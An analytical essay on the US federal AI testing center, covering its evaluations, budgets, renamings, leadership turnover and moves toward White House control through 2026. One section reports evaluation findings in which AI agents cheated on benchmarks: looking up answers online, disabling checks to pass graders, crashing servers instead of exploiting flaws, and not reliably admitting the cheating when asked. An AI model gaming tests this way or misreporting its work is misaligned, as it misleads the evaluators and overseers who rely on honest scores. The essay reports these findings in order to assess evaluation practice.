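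Leaving the evaluations to industry has another weakness. Prabhakar told the Associated Press in 2023 that market pressures limit how far even well-intentioned companies can go, according to Fortune. A company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in tests that the model passes, so someone independent should run at least some of them.

Kratsios was also less opposed to government testing than the word "hijacked" suggests. He said at CSIS that the federal government had "a very important responsibility" to evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, using experts from places such as the Energy Department's laboratories. Kelly's plan had started with something similar. He described the original institute as trying to evaluate risks related to diversity, equity and inclusion, but her slides list no such tests. They don't mention existential risk either, though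 some of the work would overlap with concerns about it, since those concerns include models that could help to make a biological weapon.

Kratsios and Prabhakar agreed even more closely on regulation. Kratsios wanted rules for particular uses, with the FDA responsible for AI in medical diagnosis and transport regulators for self-driving cars. He told the industry group that what counts as a good evaluation would also depend on the industry. He and Prabhakar disagreed mainly about how much weight existential risk deserves, which measurement alone can't settle. Kratsios thought Biden's officials had let fear of that risk dominate AI policy.

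### What CAISI learned from running tests

CAISI kept evaluating models after Kratsios's remarks. According to NIST, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026. It also published work on how to measure models, and some of its most useful findings came from its own tests.

In late 2025 NIST published an analysis by Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of how AI models cheat in evaluations. CAISI had built an AI tool to search the records of its past tests of agents, which are models that use tools to complete a task in many steps. Hamin and Edelman counted a model as cheating when it exploited a gap between what a task was supposed to measure and how the evaluators had built the task. Sometimes the model found the answer somewhere it should not have looked, and sometimes it fooled the automatic grader.

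| Test | How models cheated | Share of records with a success due to cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | Looked up or installed later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the grader's tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacking known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

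These shares are small, but they are minimums, and even a few false successes can change the ranking of models with similar scores. Other evaluators found larger effects. The same NIST analysis describes how Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of coding tasks, which a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

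The problem persisted in July 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had tried to cheat in hacking exercises. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, according to CyberScoop.

This seriously limits the comparison with clinical trials, because a drug cannot look up the answers to its own trial. But it supports what Prabhakar said about the surrounding system. A model without internet access can't search for a walkthrough, so the tools testers allow can change what a score means.

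It is also good evidence against separating measurement science from evaluation, since CAISI had records to search for cheating only because it had run the tests. Scale and other outside groups made similar discoveries, so the government doesn't have to run every test itself. But an agency will probably write better guidance for evaluators if its own staff have seen evaluations go wrong.

CAISI's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which was open for comment until March 31, 2026, addressed some of these weaknesses. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests were "only beginning to emerge". A separate NIST publication on statistics said that common methods often fail to quantify uncertainty adequately or confuse different measures of performance, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes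 New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. Two years earlier, Prabhakar had said researchers were in the early days of learning how to assess models, and they had evidently made little progress since.

Some newer tests cover a particular field. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a benchmark made in partnership with the institute, by then called CAISSI. It is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem is more specific than a general intelligence test, but a chemistry benchmark still measures what a model can do, not what a person would manage to do with its help.

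CAISSI turned to that question on November 24, 2026, with draft guidance on evaluating "uplift", the improvement in what people can do when they have AI to help them. The guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 22. The "SI" in its title stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Researchers usually measure uplift by giving some people access to a model, having others attempt the same task without it, and comparing the results. Of the institute's work on measurement, this comes closest to Prabhakar's clinical trial, because it has a comparison group and studies people using the technology. But such studies are slow, and developers may release a new model before researchers finish testing the old one.

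Another open question is how much of a test to make public. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to check AI is falling behind its capabilities, and calls for public, standardized testing tools and benchmarks. Jake Taylor runs an AI company and may have a commercial interest in this, but openness lets outsiders find mistakes. But developers can train models on published questions, deliberately or not. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, described in Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), instead grades models on exclusive data.

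NIST's face recognition tests are a good compromise because the agency keeps the photographs secret but publishes the error rates. CAISI could do the same with AI models. But by early November 2026 it had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), so outsiders could comment on its methods but not check its latest results.

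## Funding shortages and changes to the institute, 2024 to 2026

When Harris announced the institute in November 2023, Congress had given it no dedicated funding, so NIST had to start it with people and money from existing programs. A group of senators asked for $10 million, and in March 2024 Congress allowed NIST to spend up to that much on the institute. The same round of spending decisions cut NIST's overall budget of about $1.6 billion by more than 10%, roughly sixteen times the amount allowed for the institute.

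If a specialist costs the government $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, $10 million covers 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The institute could stretch the money by borrowing experts from other agencies, but it still had little funding by international standards. Britain had put an initial £100 million (about $125 million) into the taskforce that became its own AI safety institute. The gap remained in November 2026, when the Associated Press reported that the American center's annual budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

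NIST's buildings were in poor condition too. In March 2024 The Washington Post reported that mold had driven some employees out of their offices, roofs were leaking onto laboratories, and water had damaged equipment. Many precise instruments work properly only when temperature and humidity are nearly constant, so these problems are worse for a measurement laboratory than for an ordinary office. The AI staff mainly needed computers, so the leaks probably hurt them less than NIST's physicists. But NIST had to pay for both AI work and decades-overdue repairs from a shrinking budget. Congress had funded only part of the modernization plan it backed when Prabhakar ran the agency.

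### Prabhakar on resources

In June 2024 Hendrix asked Prabhakar whether NIST had the resources to set standards for AI, and mentioned the reports about its offices. She said that Biden had given the agency "some big homework assignments" and that Kelly was off to a great start. NIST had begun with a budget, she said, but "much more resource is going to be needed". She did not say how much or address the reports about the offices.

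She then said that Biden had pushed for large increases in federal research funding overall, but that Republicans in Congress and their "extreme budget caps" had caused a significant cut. She added that in the same week China had announced a 10% increase in its research spending.

Her explanation is only partly fair. House Republicans demanded the caps in 2023 as a condition for raising the government's borrowing limit, but Biden negotiated and signed the deal. The caps also limited total spending, not individual agencies' budgets. Appropriators in both parties, including the Democrats who then controlled the Senate, decided how much of the shortage NIST would bear.

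The administration's own budget request supports her claim that the institute needed much more money. For fiscal year 2025, Biden asked for close to $50 million, about five times what Congress had just allowed but still less than Britain was spending. Congress never passed a regular budget for that year. In March 2025 it mostly extended the previous year's spending levels, and the institute did not get the increase.

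On July 30, 2024, Prabhakar said at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that federal agencies spent about $3 billion or $4 billion a year on AI research, according to Brookings' *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness* (2024). She called this "pretty modest" and said it had been growing slowly for quite a while, as private investment soared. She said the computing for a single leading model cost around a billion dollars. By that estimate, a developer could spend a hundred times the institute's annual budget on computing for one of the models the institute hoped to test.

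The moderator asked about a proposal, endorsed by a Senate working group, to raise federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year. Prabhakar said this was "exactly the direction that we need to move". She pointed out that the government spent nearly $200 billion a year on research of all kinds, so AI's share would rise from about 2% to 16%.

This was mainly an argument for putting AI to good use, such as designing drugs faster. Prabhakar said the country had made a good start on managing AI's risks but had not yet invested enough to gain its benefits. She did not ask for any of the $32 billion to go to safety testing. The proposal was therefore not her budget for the institute, although 1% of it would have been $320 million.

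### A new name and a new budget, 2025 to early 2026

Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, the month Prabhakar left the White House. In February, Kelly left the institute, and news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, most of them recent hires. The institute was especially vulnerable to these cuts because it was barely a year old and had hired many of its specialists from outside the government.

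The institute survived, but in June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the title, and changed its mission statement, as MeriTalk reported. In *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) calls the renaming "more than cosmetic" and connects it to a wider effort to loosen federal oversight of AI.

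The center's stated priorities support this view. In a presentation the following March, NIST (2026) listed five: spreading the use of AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, helping Americans deploy AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list did not include safety. But the center kept testing models for dangerous abilities, which suggests that its technical work changed less than officials' justification for it.

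Funding was a more immediate threat. NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requested $831.9 million for the whole agency, a cut of about $628 million, or 43%, which was far deeper than the one Prabhakar had complained about. Congress rejected the cut, and Federal Budget IQ, which follows appropriations, reports that the final agreement gave NIST $1.85 billion, $392 million more than in 2025 and more than twice the administration's request. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so party alone does not explain how Congress treats NIST.

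Little of the increase was for the center. In the statement explaining the agreement, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement science, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. This matches the $10 million a year in the Associated Press report. It is also the same limit Congress set in 2024, though inflation has since reduced its value. Some analysts have put the center's budget at about $15 million, which is more than the statement provides, but NIST may have supported the center from other accounts.

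### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, but he held the post for only four days. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reports that the White House had Burns removed after realizing that he used to work for Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward the company.

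A Commerce official gave The Daily Signal a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked somebody else while Burns was still going through the hiring process, and thanked him for his willingness to serve. Both accounts could be true, since the official did not explain why the department changed its mind. The Post did give a reason, but it is an odd one, because where Burns had worked should have been the first thing anyone checked.

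It is reasonable to be cautious about hiring a director from a company whose models the center tests. But the same objection would apply to most people who know how to test frontier models, including Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI before Raimondo hired him in 2024. The usual remedy is to keep an official out of decisions about a former employer. Excluding such people altogether would make it much harder to find a director who understands the work.

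Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on June 30, took over as acting head of the center. Commerce expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November.

Raman therefore had to run the center alongside the rest of NIST. This was a bad time for the center to have a part-time head, because it was negotiating access to new models with companies that could refuse and could not be sure its promises would bind the White House.

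On May 5 the center announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test models before release, adding to its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days later the announcement disappeared from its website. Sources told CNN that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign.

### The pause in published reports

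In June, administration officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's new order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review.

A short pause would be easy to defend, because the government might want one procedure for all companies and some test results are dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack, for example, could help attackers. But the center could leave out such details and still report whether a model's safeguards worked.

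The halt was partial. In July the center and Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to an August letter from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The center also kept publishing guidance, including NIST's November draft on uplift.

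Khanna was more concerned that the center had reportedly stopped publicly measuring how far Chinese models repeat their government's propaganda and censorship. He is a political opponent of the administration, but Trump's own AI Action Plan had directed the center to study this and publish its findings where appropriate. Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain, by September 1, the pause and the departures of both directors. His claim that the White House forced out Fall as well as Burns conflicts with what Commerce told Axios.

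### The bill to make the center permanent

Many Republicans in Congress were friendlier to the center than the White House was. Republican Senator Budd wrote in June 2026 that more "high-quality research" by the center's experts would strengthen American developers of models and benchmarks (Budd, 2026). He sent copies to Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, among others.

That month the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the center into law. The bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, one of the laws NIST already relied on for its AI work. It would also rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials CAISI.

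A commerce secretary could then no longer close the center without Congress's consent, though a future president could still leave it understaffed or ignore its advice.

Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill would also authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The center would receive nothing until Congress appropriated the money in a separate law, and appropriators often provide less than the authorized amount. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher figure and told members it was important that the center be "adequately funded". Even the full $20 million would be small by most comparisons.

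| Spending | Millions of dollars a year | Compared with the center's $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| The center's ceiling, fiscal 2024 and 2026 | 10 | 1 |
| Amount the House bill would authorize | 20 | 2 times |
| Biden's request for the institute, fiscal 2025 | about 50 | 5 times |
| NIST's AI research and measurement, fiscal 2026 (minimum) | 55 | 5.5 times |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | about 80 | 8 times |
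| Federal AI research, by Prabhakar's 2024 estimate | 3,000 to 4,000 | 300 to 400 times |

The unanimous vote is good evidence that the center has support in both parties, but weaker evidence that the bill will become law, because the full House and Senate also have to pass it and the president has to sign it.

### Closer to the White House

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order called Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer since updated, gives the order as the reason for NASA's change of wording. By mid-October, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years.

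On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios at OSTP and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the center, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

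In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

If these reports are right, Kratsios has much more control over the center than Prabhakar apparently had. She held the same job but was not in the institute's chain of command. Kratsios had objected to NIST's safety testing and now helps run the part of the agency that does it.

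Critics fear that the White House will suppress or soften findings that embarrass the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should carry out policy on such powerful technology. An official could easily manipulate the testing of AI models without falsifying a result, either by delaying a report until the model is already in wide use or by choosing tests that a favored company's model will pass.

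Others think that a center closer to the president will have more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce prompted the move. This argument deserves some weight, since even excellent tests are of little use if the people deciding about a model never see the results. Transformer argues that the American system for vetting models has little influence on what happens, and contrasts it with Britain, where the institute is the government's main office for overseeing frontier AI.

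So far, the critics have the better evidence. Even before the latest change, White House officials had a public notice deleted and reports paused. The promised benefits have yet to appear. The center's allocation is still $10 million, and it has no permanent head. It is also unclear whether the new arrangement will improve coordination, because as many as five officials could now claim some say in the center's work: Lutnick, Raman, Kratsios, Cairncross and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump had just named his "AI czar".

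The center could gain influence without losing its independence. Its staff could brief the White House before a model's release and still publish their main findings, with dangerous details removed, on a date fixed in advance. Congress could write this schedule into the law authorizing the center, so that officials who wanted to hold back a report would have to explain the delay.
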